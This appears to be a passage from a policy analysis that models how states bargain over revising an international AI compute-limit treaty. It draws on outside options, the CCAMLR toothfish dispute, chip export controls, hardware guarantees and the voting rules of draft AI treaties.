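The calculations so far have kept all five states in the treaty and taken the fallback from its text. But governments sometimes disagree about what the text means. They can also leave, exempt themselves from a decision or act without the others. A state's outside option is what it can secure in one of these ways instead of accepting the result of a vote. If that option is good enough, the others have to take it into account when they bargain, whatever the legal fallback is.

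### Acting without the Security Council

Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, modelled bargaining between a superpower and other states that can veto its proposals but cannot stop it from acting alone or with an ally. The ability to act outside the Council lets the superpower reach agreements that the other states would veto if it lacked that option, but these agreements are usually not at the superpower's ideal point.

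A variant of the five-state example shows how this can happen. Suppose every state has a veto, the limit of 25 persists, and A controls enough of the chip supply to hold everyone to 23 by itself. The lost sales and damaged alliances would be as bad for A as a limit 1.5 steps from the one it prefers. A would still act, because 25 is two steps away. D and E can no longer keep 25 by voting no, because refusing an offer leaves them with 23. D therefore accepts any limit from 23 to 27, and E any limit from 23 to 29. If A proposes, the limit is 23. If E proposes, the limit is 24, because B refuses anything higher, although A would accept up to 24.5 to avoid acting alone. If A could not act alone, the limit would stay at 25 in both cases.

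If A lost 2.5 steps by acting alone, it would rather accept a limit of 25, and its threat would be empty. The other states may not know whether A would lose 1.5 steps or 2.5. Voeten found that uncertainty about the threat can lead to unilateral action that everyone would prefer to avoid. If E wrongly thinks that A is bluffing and refuses a limit of 24, A imposes 23 and loses 1.5 steps, and no state does better than it would have done at 24. The uncertainty can also produce joint action that the superpower would not have started by itself, as when A is bluffing and E believes it.

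Voeten used the model to explain Council decisions in the 1990s, including the failed attempt to agree on intervention in Kosovo. Russia and China opposed authorising force and could veto the Council's approval, but NATO bombed Yugoslavia without it in March 1999. A veto that others can bypass matters only to the extent that acting without approval hurts them, for example because allies stay out.

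### Withdrawal, objection and reservation

Treaty law also gives outside options to states that are not superpowers. A state that withdraws is freed from its obligations after a notice period and loses its vote, as Japan did when it left the whaling commission. A state that objects to a change in an annex stays in the treaty and keeps its vote, but the change does not bind it. A state can also make a reservation when it joins, declaring that it excludes or modifies a particular provision.

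Under the whaling convention, a change to the Schedule takes effect 90 days after the commission notifies governments of it, unless one of them objects. An objection delays the change for everyone by another 90 days, which gives other governments time to object too. The change then binds every government that has not objected. The extra delay makes sense because a government may accept a restriction only if its competitors do.

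Norway, Japan, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the International Whaling Commission's 1982 ban on commercial whaling. Norway has kept its objection, so it hunts minke whales under its own quotas and still votes in the commission. Japan dropped its objection in the 1980s after the United States threatened its access to fish in American waters. Iceland had not objected, so it left in 1992 and returned in 2002 with a reservation against the ban.

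If states have an objection right, the conference can still adopt any limit that four of the five states support under the four-vote rule. But E will let a limit bind it only if it likes that limit at least as much as being exempt. A limit will therefore bind all five states only if E accepts it, as if the vote required unanimity.

A reservation can allow more limits to pass while reducing the number that would apply to everyone. Suppose E joins the compute treaty with a reservation that exempts it from any limit stricter than 25. A, B and C then propose 24 but need one more vote. E has no reason to refuse, and it may welcome a limit that restricts D's developers and not its own. If E votes yes, the limit passes and binds D but not E. Some treaties, including the Montreal Protocol and the Paris climate agreement, allow no reservations.

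### What A can obtain if E can leave

In the comparison of default rules, A obtained its ideal point of 23 when the old limit lapsed and four votes were enough, because it didn't need E's vote. That result changes if E can leave. Suppose that E's departure would make the treaty collapse, because the others would not keep a limit that E ignored. Leaving then has the same result as a lapse, a fallback of 28, which is two steps from E's ideal point. Leaving also costs E something extra, c, such as lost trade or access to chips. E stays in under a limit x if

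26 − x ≤ 2 + c

so the strictest limit that keeps E in the treaty is 24 − c.

| Extra cost to E of leaving | Strictest limit E will stay for | A proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| 1 | 23 | 23 |
| 2 | 22 | 23 |

If E would lose half a step by leaving, A proposes 23.5 instead of 23, since a collapse would leave A five steps from its ideal point. If E would lose nothing, the result is 24, the same as if E had a veto. Once the loss reaches a full step, E's right to leave no longer affects the result.

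The effect is larger when the treaty tightens the limit to 23 on schedule. Under unanimity, A could previously refuse every looser limit and let the schedule take effect. With an exit cost of half a step, E would leave at 23 and the treaty would collapse, so the real fallback is 28 even though the legal one is still 23. If E proposes 26, every state now accepts it. A schedule strict enough that a state would rather leave than comply may therefore give the strict states a worse result than a fixed limit of 25.

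These results assume that the treaty collapses if E leaves. If the other four would keep their limit anyway, leaving is more attractive, because E could train at 26 while its rivals held back. With an exit cost of half a step, E would stay only for a limit of 25.5 or looser. A would have to choose between a limit that loose and a strict limit without E.

### The toothfish fishery that may or may not be closed

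The exit calculation assumes that everyone knows what follows a failed vote. Members of CCAMLR, the commission that let the krill ceilings expire, disagree about this in another fishery. It catches Patagonian toothfish, sold in American restaurants as Chilean sea bass, around South Georgia, an island that Britain governs and Argentina claims. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida gives the history in *Southern Cross Seafoods, LLC v. United States*. Boats fished there without a catch limit until 1986, when the members adopted a measure for setting each season's limits at the meeting before it. They adopted limits by consensus from 1990 until 2021. The measure did not specify what would apply if they failed to adopt any.

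Boats caught 1,813 tonnes in the 2021 season, according to CCAMLR. In October 2021 Russia refused to join a consensus on the next limit, although most members thought the proposed figure was based on the best available science. Britain complained that this was the first time in the commission's history that an established fishery had been "completely blocked". Eight months after Russia's refusal, Britain issued licences to fish there without an agreed limit.

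MercoPress (2022) reported that the licences went to four British-flagged vessels. SeafoodSource's *Judge backs move blocking shipments of UK-caught Chilean sea bass* reported that the authorities in South Georgia set a catch limit of 1,670 tonnes, below what CCAMLR's scientists had recommended. The limit was therefore stricter than the one Russia had blocked, but Britain had set it without the other members' agreement.

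Most of the fish had previously gone to the United States. Firstpost's *Fishy business* put the trade at about three million pounds a year, worth about $50 million. The British government and the American importer had asked whether the United States would still admit the fish. In April, NOAA (2022), the American fisheries agency, told a congressional subcommittee chair it had advised them that American law would prohibit imports. When Britain licensed its boats, it therefore knew they might lose their main market. Argentina had also protested to the commission.

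In September 2022 the American government refused an application from the importer Southern Cross Seafoods. It reasoned that if a missing limit left the fishery open, any member could fish without restriction by blocking the limit. The company sued, arguing that CCAMLR had never explicitly banned the fishing. Federal judge David Leibowitz ruled against the company on 31 March 2025 (Nashua Telegraph, *Judge blocks imports of some Chilean sea bass from Antarctica*, 2025). SeafoodSource's *US judge upholds ban on Chilean sea bass imports* quotes him as calling unlimited fishing under a conservation treaty "absurd, illogical". He accepted the government's view that without a limit nobody may fish for toothfish there.

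Under the government's reading, a missing limit closes the fishery, so any member that wants it closed can also get its way by blocking the limit. NOAA wrote that the members who spoke on the matter saw no basis for Russia's refusal, and the United States had told the commission that there was no scientific reason to close the fishery. Yet the American reading gave Russia's refusal much of its effect. The judge's reasoning is strongest against unlimited fishing, which Britain had not allowed, and weaker against a government that sets a cautious limit of its own.

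The ruling also settled only what the United States may import. The court noted that closing the fishery was up to the commission, not the American government. In October 2026 Britain proposed a limit for the 2026/27 season, and the commission's members again failed to agree, in line with Russia's position. Fishnews, citing Russia's state fisheries institute, describes the fishery as still closed. According to Newsinfo, Russia wants international longline surveys, which would estimate the stock without relying on data from the fishing fleet.

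When the krill fishery's ceilings expired, nobody concluded that the fishery had closed, because the trigger level still applied. The toothfish fishery had no second limit, and governments acted on whichever reading of the rules they could enforce. Britain controlled the licences and the United States controlled its own market, so in practice the fallback was a small British-licensed catch that could not be sold in the United States. If the members had agreed in 1986 that the last limit would stay in force until they replaced it, Russia's refusal would have made little difference.

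A compute treaty could repeat this mistake by setting its limit for two years at a time without specifying what follows. Suppose all five states have a veto and the period is about to end. A expects other governments to treat any run above 23 as forbidden unless the parties have approved a looser limit. E expects there to be no limit, which counts as 28. A will then accept only 23, and E will accept nothing below 24, so no limit is acceptable to both. If both expected 28, A would accept 24. Disagreement about the fallback can therefore prevent a deal that either side would make if it knew it was wrong about the fallback. A written clause reduces the risk but does not remove it, since Russia and China still deny that the sanctions on Iran returned.

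### Using trade to change the no-deal outcome

A government can also make having no deal worse for the state it wants to persuade. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept an agreement to slow AI development if it would leave China permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The obvious way to throttle is to restrict trade in the chips that Chinese developers need. The threat has a similar goal to their 2025 paper, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, which argued for collaboration over a race.

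In the five-state example, throttling increases E's loss from staying outside the treaty. If that loss rises from half a step to a full step, the strictest limit E will accept moves from 23.5 to 23. If E also thinks the treaty would freeze it in second place behind A, and minds this as much as another half step, the strictest limit it will accept returns to 23.5. Better terms, like threats, can lead a state to accept a limit it would otherwise reject.

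One objection is that carrying out the threat would hurt the country making it, which makes the threat less credible. Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*, an opinion piece from November 2026, reports that the United States had stopped Chinese laboratories from renting advanced American chips located abroad. The Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks technology companies listed in Hong Kong, had fallen 13% in two weeks. But the piece raises the question of whether America can do this without hurting itself. China could also retaliate, as it did in 2025 with controls on rare earths.

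The United States also cannot threaten to impose a restriction that is already in force; it can only offer to lift it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of the controls, and considers a middle path more likely. For bargaining, a middle path could be the worst of the three. China has little reason to make concessions if it doubts that Washington would lift the controls in return, or if loose enforcement means the controls do it little harm.

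Pressure may also improve China's outside option over time. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* argues that export restrictions encourage other suppliers to emerge, and that these tend to remain. It cites a Chinese model released in June 2026 and reportedly trained on domestic chips. Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'* predicts that constraints on China will inevitably strengthen its ability to innovate independently. As a Chinese state newspaper, Global Times has an interest in persuading Americans that pressure is futile.

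China's own chip production still seems to have been a weak alternative to imports in 2026. Noahpinion's *America's chip export controls are working* quotes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that China would make only 1–2% as much AI computing power as the United States that year. Huawei did not plan to match Nvidia's H200 chip before the end of 2027. If the estimate is right, a threat to withhold chips is strong now and will weaken as Chinese production grows, which is a reason to use it early if at all.

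Others doubt that the United States needs a deal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. It concludes that the United States could slow down by itself and probably keep its lead, though limits on compute would use up a good deal of it. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one and considers the consequences of slowing down manageable. It also discusses what would happen if export controls failed.

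If they are right, the United States has a better outside option and can refuse bad terms. But slowing down alone would also improve China's outside option. China would benefit from American restraint without a deal, and would have less reason to accept a limit of its own.

### Fallbacks built into chips

Part of the trouble in the toothfish dispute was that people had to interpret the fallback, whereas hardware could enforce one directly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes putting a small "guarantee processor" on AI chips to make verifiable claims about what a chip has done and will do. In one version, the chips would follow rules that the participating states could update. Each update would expire after a limited time, with a baseline set of rules as the fallback. A state using these chips could not evade the fallback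 simply by disputing its legal meaning.

A state that could still make its own chips without the processor has an outside option, so the others must keep the agreement attractive to it. Each increase in its chip production gives it a reason to reopen the terms. Aarne and Petrie expect the parties to monitor and renegotiate the technical thresholds that determine which chips the system covers.

In the exit calculation, suppose E loses one step by leaving while it depends on foreign chips, and that this loss shrinks by a quarter of a step each year as its own production grows. The strictest limit that keeps E in the treaty then loosens from 23 to 24 over four years. After that, E loses nothing by leaving, and making more chips gives it no further leverage unless the states' ideal points change or the treaty could survive without E. Renegotiation would be frequent during those years, but this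 source of pressure would be temporary. The pressure is also limited as long as a state can produce only a small fraction of the chips it would need.

Inspections could make secret production harder. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive testing of a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. At that rate, inspectors would have about a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips. Aarne and Petrie also want a registry of chip factories, and expect intelligence agencies to look for violations. These measures would help against a state that cheats while staying in the agreement, but would do little about one that leaves openly and builds its own chips.

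States might also refuse to rely on the hardware for fear that a rival had hidden a weakness in it. One of Aarne and Petrie's designs for rivals that do not trust each other uses two processors, one from each bloc, and the chip could lock down if their outputs did not match. The fallback would then be a chip that doesn't work, and either bloc could in principle trigger it with a faulty processor. Aarne and Petrie also warn that if one bloc made the processor that governs the other's chips, it might exploit deliberate flaws to restrict them. A government that feared this would have a reason to build its own chips even if it did not object to the compute limit.

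## Why states bargain over the default rule itself

A clearly written fallback prevents some disputes, but the states first have to agree on what it says. Which states gain blocking power depends on whether the limit persists, lapses or tightens on schedule, so each government has a reason to push for the clause that will favour it later. The dispute over Japan's 2018 "Way Forward" package was partly about this, because the package would have lowered the majority needed to change whale catch limits. Japan needed three-quarters of the votes to pass it, under the rule it wanted to replace.

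### Voting on how to vote

States must also vote to adopt a default rule, and the reversion point for that vote is no treaty. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, an international conference adopts the text of a treaty by two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. States had to agree on that two-thirds rule too, and on how to agree on it. In practice this regress stops at consent, because a treaty does not bind a state that refuses to join.

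The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave a reason for stopping there. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they argued that if reaching agreement took almost no effort, a rational person would always want unanimity, since nobody could then make him worse off without his consent. Agreement is rarely that easy, so people accept less demanding rules for everyday decisions. The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017) explains that Buchanan insisted on unanimity only for choosing the rules themselves.

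Unanimity at that stage may produce deadlock. Buchanan and Tullock answered that people choosing long-lasting rules cannot tell how those rules will affect them later, so they have little reason to hold out for a rule that favours their present position.

### What A and E would sign

The five-state example can test this answer. Suppose the states have agreed on a starting limit of 25 and on revising it by unanimity, and only the default rule is still open. One revision vote will follow, in which A and E are equally likely to be the proposer. Each state's loss is the squared distance between its ideal point and the limit after that vote. Having no treaty and letting the treaty lapse both count as a limit of 28.

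| Default rule | Limit after the vote | Loss at A's ideal point (23) | Loss at E's ideal point (26) | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persists | 25 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Lapses | 24 or 26 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Tightens on schedule | 23 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Technical body decides | 24 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| No treaty | 28 | 25 | 4 | 14.5 |

If A and E know their future ideal points, A asks for the tightening schedule and E asks for a limit that persists. A would sign a treaty with any of the four defaults, because having no treaty is far worse for it. E prefers no treaty to the schedule and is indifferent between no treaty and the technical body's limit of 24. The other three states prefer all four defaults to no treaty. So if one state drafts the text and the others can only accept or refuse it, A as drafter gives the decision to the technical body, while E as drafter makes the limit persist.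 The proposer's advantage in the setter model thus applies to writing the treaty as well as to revising it.

The states would also find it hard to change the default later. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli 2003) describes a test by the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson, who call a voting rule self-stable if no other rule could defeat it in a vote held under the existing rule. The same test works for defaults. Under unanimity, all five states would agree to replace a lapse with a limit that persists. Each of the other three defaults would survive, because A or E would veto every alternative.

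Now suppose that one of A and E will end up at 23 and the other at 26, with equal chances of either arrangement. Each expects the average loss in the last column, so they rank the defaults identically. A persisting limit and the technical body's number tie for first, but both states would prefer a written fallback of 24.5, which has an average loss of 2.25. They would sign a treaty with any of the four rather than have no treaty.

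This agreement depends partly on the assumption that a state's loss grows faster than distance. If loss grew only in proportion to distance, every limit between 23 and 26 would have the same average loss of 1.5. A and E would then have nothing to disagree about, but also no reason to choose one clause over another.

Uncertainty can help even when the chances aren't equal. Suppose E is fairly sure it will stay at the loose end, but sees some chance of changing places with A. If that chance is more than one in six, E prefers even the tightening schedule to no treaty. It will still argue for a persisting limit over the technical body's number until the chance reaches one half. A little uncertainty may therefore be enough to get a state to sign, but states need much more of it to agree on the best clause.

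### Rules that an outvoted state will follow

A state gains little by winning a favourable clause if the others later ignore it. Maggi and Morelli ask which voting rules sovereign states will actually obey. In their model, members vote repeatedly on joint actions that work only if everyone takes part. Each member learns whether it gains or loses from an action only when the issue comes up. An outvoted member can refuse to take part, but the others then stop cooperating for good. It therefore complies if

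cost of complying once ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × average value of membership per vote

where δ is the weight it gives the next vote relative to the present one.

For example, suppose that tightening the limit gives each supporter a gain of 0.5 and each opponent a loss of 1, and that each of the five states is equally likely to support or oppose it, independently of the others. The best rule is then to require four votes, because four supporters gain 2 in total and the opponent loses 1, while three supporters gain only 1.5 and the two opponents lose 2. Membership is worth about 0.047 per vote to each state on average, so an outvoted state complies only if δ is at least 0.955.

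Under unanimity, membership is worth only a third as much, but no state has to act against its interests. Maggi and Morelli find that unanimity is the best workable rule when states value the future too little to sustain the best majority rule. Requiring a larger majority doesn't help, because an outvoted state still gains just as much by refusing to comply.

Frequent votes make compliance easier. In the example, a government that values next year at 96% of this year passes the test if the parties vote annually but fails if they vote every second year, because δ falls to about 0.92. Compensation also helps. If the four supporters together gave the outvoted state 0.5, perhaps in chips, the required δ would fall to about 0.914 and the government would pass even with votes every second year.

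Maggi and Morelli also show that, for a middle range of δ, the best arrangement requires unanimity on high-stakes issues and a majority on technical ones. For a compute treaty, that could mean requiring unanimity to change the limit and a majority to change the counting method, as long as a majority could not use the method to move the limit.

States can't use the model to choose a default, because it assumes that the old arrangement continues whenever a vote fails. But it does show that some defaults a state might win during drafting are worth less than they appear, such as a tightening schedule that favors A but that E would leave the treaty rather than obey.

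### When the leading states can see ahead

The states that lead in AI can probably predict their future rank. Estimates of the American lead over China in models and computing power suggest that the ranking will last through at least the first few revision votes. Leading states will find it harder to predict which limit they will want, because a strict limit could preserve their lead while a loose one would let them use it. An accident or a change of government could also alter their views.

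Evidence from other treaties is mixed on whether states keep the same position over time. Norway voted against the whaling ban in 1982 and still hunts whales under its objection. But Russia joined the consensus on toothfish limits for three decades before refusing in 2021. A government whose developers already train close to the compute limit is probably closer to Norway's case, since the limit restricts an industry it already has. It can expect to favor a looser limit for some years unless its view of the danger changes.

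If the leading states can predict which side they will be on, the argument from uncertainty fails for them, and they will bargain as A and E do when they know their ideal points. Maggi and Morelli acknowledge that their results assume states cannot predict this. They suggest, without proving it, that a country with less to lose if the organisation collapses is harder to punish, so the best workable rule may give powerful members a veto. *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (2020) studies a similar model and finds that the best arrangement gives members different voting weights, which in some cases resemble the distribution of voting power in the United Nations.

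States would still argue over the default even if a leader had a veto. A leader that expects to want a loose limit would want the limit to stay in place until revised, whereas one that expects to want a strict limit would prefer a schedule that tightens it.

States may also expect their bargaining strength to change. The political scientist Dustin Tingley finds that the more a side that could lose strength values the future, the more reason it has to choose a wasteful outcome, such as war, because the side that gains strength cannot credibly promise not to use it later. The American advantage in chips raises the same problem for a treaty. If Washington expects its lead to shrink, it has a reason to insist now on a default that will be hard to change. Beijing has a reason to wait, or to accept only a default that the parties must soon renegotiate.

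### Defaults that nobody wants

Contract lawyers have faced a similar question about which term should apply when an agreement leaves one out. The usual answer is the term most parties would have chosen. In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that lawmakers should sometimes set a "penalty default", a term that at least one side dislikes enough to negotiate a different one. If a sales contract omits the price, American law supplies a reasonable one, but it will not supply a missing quantity, so the parties have to write one down.

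This idea is hard to apply to the compute limit because any penalty expressed as a limit favours one side. The only number equally far from A's and E's ideal points is 24.5, which is a compromise between them, not a penalty. Any limit looser than 26 is three steps further from A's ideal point than from E's, and any limit stricter than 23 is three steps further from E's than from A's.

The drafters could use something else as the penalty. Suppose the limit of 25 persists, but a failed vote also hurts every state as much as one extra step would, perhaps through a suspension of chip deliveries. All five would then accept any limit from 24 to 26. This breaks the deadlock, but A gets 24 if it is the proposer and E gets 26, as they would after a lapse. All five states would prefer a limit that simply persists to a gamble on who proposes. Unlike Ayres and Gertner's lawmakers, who impose penalties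 on other people's contracts, treaty drafters would have to impose them on themselves. They might do so if they expected a persisting limit to become bad for everyone as algorithms improve.

The parties may also fail to agree despite the penalty. In 2011 the United States Congress scheduled automatic spending cuts, divided equally between defence and other programmes, to push Democrats and Republicans towards a budget deal. The committee assigned to negotiate the deal failed, and the cuts began in March 2013.

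*Bargaining Power Theory Of Default Rules*, an essay on contract law, argues instead that when a term divides the gains from a deal, the default should follow the parties' relative bargaining strength, because that is the term they would have negotiated. In a compute treaty, such a default would favour E, which has less to fear from having no treaty. E would be more likely to sign the treaty, but the clause would preserve the balance of power on the day of signing, which could soon be out of date.

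States can also avoid the argument and sign sooner by leaving the clause out, but the toothfish dispute shows that the omission can cause problems decades later.

### Why a lasting default is harder to agree on

Researchers have often treated a long future as helpful to cooperation between states, since states that will keep dealing with each other have more to lose by cheating. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts this but adds that states must first choose which agreement to enforce. The longer it will last, the more each state gains by holding out for its preferred version. Patience (a high δ) makes a majority rule easier to enforce in Maggi and Morelli's model, but in Fearon's model it can also delay agreement on what to enforce.

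His simplest model has two states and two possible agreements. Both states prefer either agreement to none, but each prefers a different one and waits for the other to give way. If the game isn't settled at once, the average delay in years is

(x − y) / (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)))

where x − y is the yearly difference between a state's better and worse agreement, c₁ and c₂ are the two states' yearly costs of having no agreement, and r is the yearly rate at which they discount the future. Suppose the difference is 1 and each state's cost is 5. The average delay is one year if they discount the future by 10% a year, two years at 5% and five years at 2%. These figures describe the slowest outcomes that the model allows. It can also produce quicker ones.

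A default rule is especially prone to this problem because the parties can change the limit at each revision, but the same default applies to every revision. In the example, E loses 8 more per vote under the tightening schedule than under a persisting limit, while A loses 4 more per vote under the persisting limit. Over ten votes, those differences add up to 80 and 40. If neither state knows which side it will be on, both prefer the persisting limit however many votes there are. A longer treaty therefore worsens the conflict only between states that can predict their side. Later positions are harder to predict, but states that discount the future care most about the early votes, when their positions are easiest to predict.

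Fearon's evidence comes from trade and arms control. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions only in 1967, just before the US government's negotiating authority expired. In 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American arms production indefinitely, and that this bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished". After satellites made it possible to monitor missile deployments in the early 1960s, the main obstacle to the SALT I treaty was disagreement over which missiles to count and what levels to set. Fearon offered only a preliminary assessment, because he lacked the space for an extensive test.

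The model also has only two possible agreements. Fearon notes that when states can split the difference, bargaining theory gives no clear prediction about delay. In talks among many states, a state that holds out also risks the others going ahead without it. That risk would put pressure on a state with little AI industry but hardly any on the United States or China, because if either stayed out, the compute limit would not cover many of the largest training runs.

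Limiting how long the default lasts would lower the stakes of bargaining over it. Fearon cites the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, who argues that states unsure how a treaty's benefits will be divided can agree for a limited time and renegotiate once they know more. A and E might likewise accept a five-year default that one of them would refuse if it were permanent.

The drafters would still have to decide what happens after five years. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union proposed a nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of unlimited duration, while Italy and West Germany, among others, wanted a time limit. They compromised on a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect, at which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The treaty did not list termination as an option. In 1995 the parties extended it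 indefinitely.

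## How draft AI treaties assign blocking power over the compute limit

The states that negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide who would vote on extending it and which options the voters would have. Governments have not yet negotiated similar rules for a compute limit, but researchers have drafted some. Most of the drafts specify who may propose a new limit, how many must agree to it and what happens if too few do. These rules can be used to work out who could block a stricter limit and who could block a looser one.

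In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they add that frontier development can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Two governments could accept both points and still want different limits, so they would need a rule for revising the existing limit.

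### A council of two

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition that any country may join, governed by an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The Council decides by consensus, and if its members cannot agree, "the proposed changes are not adopted". The limit of 10^24 FLOP then stays in place, so either government can block a stricter or a looser limit.

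Parties outside the Council can send it recommendations, which it may ignore. An amendment takes effect once the Council agrees, so a country such as France or Japan would have no vote on the limit and could avoid a new one only by leaving the treaty.

The Council can change the limit by amending the treaty, but a technical body under a Director-General would normally keep it up to date. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change the limit immediately. That change needs the Council's approval to last beyond thirty days.

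| Route | Who acts | If one power objects | If one power doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update | technical body | old limit stays | new limit stands |
| Emergency change | Director-General | old limit returns after 30 days | old limit returns after 30 days |
| Amendment | Council | old limit stays | old limit stays |

As the last column shows, a distracted or divided government lets an ordinary update through but ends an emergency one, even though the emergency change is more urgent. The first entry in that column depends on how governments read the text. Articles IV and XIV let the technical body change the limit subject to a veto, but Article III only lets it propose changes, so a government could argue that its silence was not consent.

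Articles III and XIV set no deadline for a veto. If the technical body tightened the limit to 23.5 and nobody objected, one power might still claim the right to veto the update three years later. An amendment would be safer for the side that wanted the change, because both powers would have to agree to undo it.

The thirty-day rule has gaps too. The Council's members have a general veto over the technical body, and it is unclear whether they could use it before the thirty days are up. If they could, they could block even an emergency change. If not, the Director-General might announce the same change again on day 31, since the clause doesn't forbid it. Recall presumably takes consensus, so a power that liked the change could protect the Director-General until the four-year term ended. Appointment also takes consensus, so a power that wanted no emergency changes could leave the post empty,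 much as Russia and China have left the UN committee on the Iran sanctions without a chair.

Thirty days is also short compared with a political crisis, but a training run can finish in much less time. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips at half their full speed would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would need just over a day. If an emergency limit lapsed, a developer with an approved run ready could therefore finish it before the Council met again.

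### Inspectors who can refuse a run

Under this draft, inspectors can restrict training without a Council vote. Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from one American and one Chinese inspector, both present at the site. Either may refuse or ask for modifications, and the draft does not list the permitted grounds for refusal.

Blocking has different effects on the limit and on individual runs. If the two governments disagree about the limit, it stays at 24, but if their inspectors disagree about a particular run between 22 and 24, the run does not go ahead. A power that wants a limit of 23 can therefore approve every run up to 23 and refuse every larger one, which makes 23 the effective limit without a vote. The other power could retaliate by refusing runs too, but this would be a weak threat because the stricter power wanted fewer large runs anyway. The tactic may not be worth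 using over small differences, since the rival might respond by no longer admitting the stricter power's inspectors.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a compute threshold above which developers face audits. A network of AI safety institutes, rather than governments' inspectors, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The threshold in such a treaty mainly determines which projects the institutes examine, so a state would care as much about the institutes' voting rule as about the threshold itself.

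### Why Scher and colleagues chose consensus

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for their rules. Having few decision-makers makes the agreement more flexible, and requiring consensus helps it resist short-term pressure to relax the limits. MIRI's summary of the draft strengthens the second reason by suggesting that the political will for a treaty might come from a crisis or near miss. Governments would then set the limit when their ideal points were unusually strict, and the consensus rule would preserve it after the alarm had faded.

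Consensus, however, protects only the number, and a fixed number becomes a looser limit as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite the threefold yearly saving in compute used in an earlier section. They set the limit a factor of three below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, so the margin is worth about one year of progress at that rate. After that, a power that wants a looser limit benefits while the number stays fixed, and it can veto any update. They propose restricting the research that produces better algorithms, which would slow the loosening. If those restrictions worked, this objection to consensus would be much weaker. They acknowledge that some progress may get through, and that a single invention can be worth two years of ordinary progress.

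Another objection is that consensus is too slow. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column from October 2026, argues that a decade-long, consensus-driven process can't keep pace with AI. Its example is a group of experts that the UN first convened in 2004 to discuss cyberspace, which took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms. A council of two could move faster. But the column also notes that consensus works only when the main adversaries take part, and in this draft they are the Council's only members.

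Enforcement has the same weakness because the Council decides by consensus whether a party has broken the agreement, so China or the United States could apparently block a verdict against itself. A party with credible evidence of work towards superintelligence can still take "Protective Actions", ranging up to cyber and military attacks, but must first try milder measures unless the case is urgent. The Council reviews these actions afterwards, when China or the United States could again block a finding against itself.

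### Fifteen members and a majority

A treaty draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, shares much of its wording with this one and contains the same limit of 24 in Article IV. Its voting rules are very different. Under Article III, each of the Executive Council's 15 members has one vote and none has a veto. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and countries elect the other ten members for two-year terms.

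A technical secretariat, acting through its Director-General, proposes changes to the limit. The Council has 24 hours to reach consensus. If it can't, it votes, and the change passes if a majority of members "present and voting" accept it. Otherwise the Council rejects the change and the old limit stays. At least ten members must attend. The number of votes needed depends on how many members come and how many abstain:

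| Members attending | Votes cast | Votes in favour that pass a change | Votes against that defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 8 | 8 |
| 15 | 14 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If ten members attend and all of them vote, six can change the limit and five can block a change, because a tie counts as a rejection. Abstentions lower both figures, and if nine members abstain, a single vote decides the matter. Another line of the article requires only "a majority" for most decisions, so a government that lost by six votes to four might claim that this means eight of the fifteen members.

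Members can sometimes block a proposal with fewer people by staying away than by voting no. When all 15 members vote, eight must vote no to defeat a proposal, but if six are absent, the Council has no quorum and can't vote. The five permanent members would need only one ally for such a boycott. A boycott works well against emergency changes, which follow nearly the same thirty-day rule as in the draft by Scher and colleagues. If the Director-General cuts the limit and six members refuse to meet for a month, the old limit returns.

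The Secretariat has the same power as the agenda setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model. Under the treaty, it proposes changes to the limit, and the Council accepts or rejects them. No clause lets the Council substitute its own number. Members who dislike the proposals can recall the Director-General, but that takes a two-thirds vote, so if all 15 vote, six can block the recall.

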